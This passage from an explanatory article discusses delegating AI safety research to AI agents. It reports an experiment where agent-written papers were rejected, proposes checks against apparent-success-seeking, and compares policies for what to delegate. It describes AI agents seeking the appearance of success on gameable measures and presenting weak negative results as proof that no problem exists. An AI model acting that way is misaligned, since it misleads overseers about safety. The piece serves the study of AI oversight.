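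The developer proposed scoring such tasks twice before people hand research to AI, once with the measure a user would normally look at and once with a measure that is harder to game. A large gap between the two scores would be a sign of apparent-success-seeking. The unseen benchmark in the study by Chen and colleagues serves much the same purpose as the second measure, but nobody has such a measure for a conceptual argument about future systems.

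### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on research that has no score to improve. They took the central questions from two papers that human researchers had written for NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, which is close to safety research. The other was about how to detect that a model has been given data unlike its training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in credit for the model, plus separate credit for experiments, to write a paper on each. The human authors then reviewed the results.

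Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the humans'. But they dropped those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on the first question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of the model credit unspent.

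The agents could also have AI systems review their drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although they needed to start again. Since both papers were bad, the test can't show whether the AI reviewer can recognise good research or would have rejected any paper.

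Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents had abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. That is reassuring, but the agents also presented weak negative results as findings. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. This mistake would be dangerous in safety research, because a test too small to find a problem can be taken as evidence that there isn't one.

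The rejections support Leike in one respect, since experts recognized the papers' flaws within days. But these experts had spent months on the same questions, and most AI-written research won't have reviewers with that background. The experts also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

Two papers are a very small sample. Repeating one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, but stronger models may do better. The results fit those of Chen and colleagues quite well, since the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded when it had a score to measure its progress and failed when it had to judge its progress itself.

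### Delegating the experiments but not the conclusions

The three policies agree more about the experiments than about the conclusions. The table applies each of them to four kinds of safety research.

| Work | Checkable-only rule | Case for delegating uncheckable work | Stakes rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a training method that improves benchmarks | Delegate, with benchmarks the AI can't see | Delegate | Delegate, and test more before using it in a released model |
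| Writing and running an experiment | Delegate if somebody can check the code and data | Delegate | Delegate, with more checks if a release depends on it |
| Developing a conceptual argument | Use AI for ideas only | Delegate if AI does it as well as people | Delegate early exploration |
| Deciding whether a system is safe to release | Don't delegate | Delegate once AI is more reliable than people | People decide, with AI's work as one source |

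The case for delegating uncheckable work is weakest in the last row. People can rely on a doctor they can't judge because they have other reasons to trust doctors. Safety research is supposed to find out whether anyone has such reasons to trust an AI, so a developer who delegated it would be relying on the AI's trustworthiness to establish that the AI is trustworthy. Supporters can fairly reply that human experts may also be wrong and that AI should be compared with them, but nobody can yet measure which is more reliable.

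Under partial delegation, AI systems run the experiments and people draw the conclusions. Chen and colleagues propose a similar split, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, AI searches for methods, and people refine the promising ones. Leike has written that most alignment research is "not very crisp," and that Anthropic therefore had its automated researchers work on ways for people to supervise tasks they can judge only weakly. If that work succeeds, people will be able to safely delegate more kinds of work.

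The line is hard to maintain, though. A commenter on Leike's 2026 essay argues that every part of the research process involves judgment, including the parts that look well defined. An AI that runs an experiment also decides what to plot, which odd results to mention and how to describe them. A person who then writes the conclusion makes the last decision, but the AI has already made many smaller ones. If copies of one model make them all, the same bias could affect every experiment. Inspecting the raw data and rerunning some experiments with a different model would help, but checking every choice this way would take too much work.

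Reviewing also takes a lot of people. If a careful expert needs two days to review an AI-written paper, and 100 agents each produce one every six days, keeping up would take about 33 reviewers working every day. Chen and colleagues have their agents write a short paper on each method before they see its results, which makes the work easier to follow and stops an agent from inventing a justification afterwards. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests having AI systems periodically condense the findings of a large body of research into a few new studies that people can read properly. People would then depend on the AI not to leave out anything important.

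Developers could at least measure how well their reviewers do. They could give agents problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, or have one AI hide errors in papers while reviewers with AI help try to find them. A reviewer who misses half of the planted errors shouldn't be the last check before a release. But these tests rely on AI systems that people can understand, so a good result would be little evidence that reviewers can correctly judge a more capable system.
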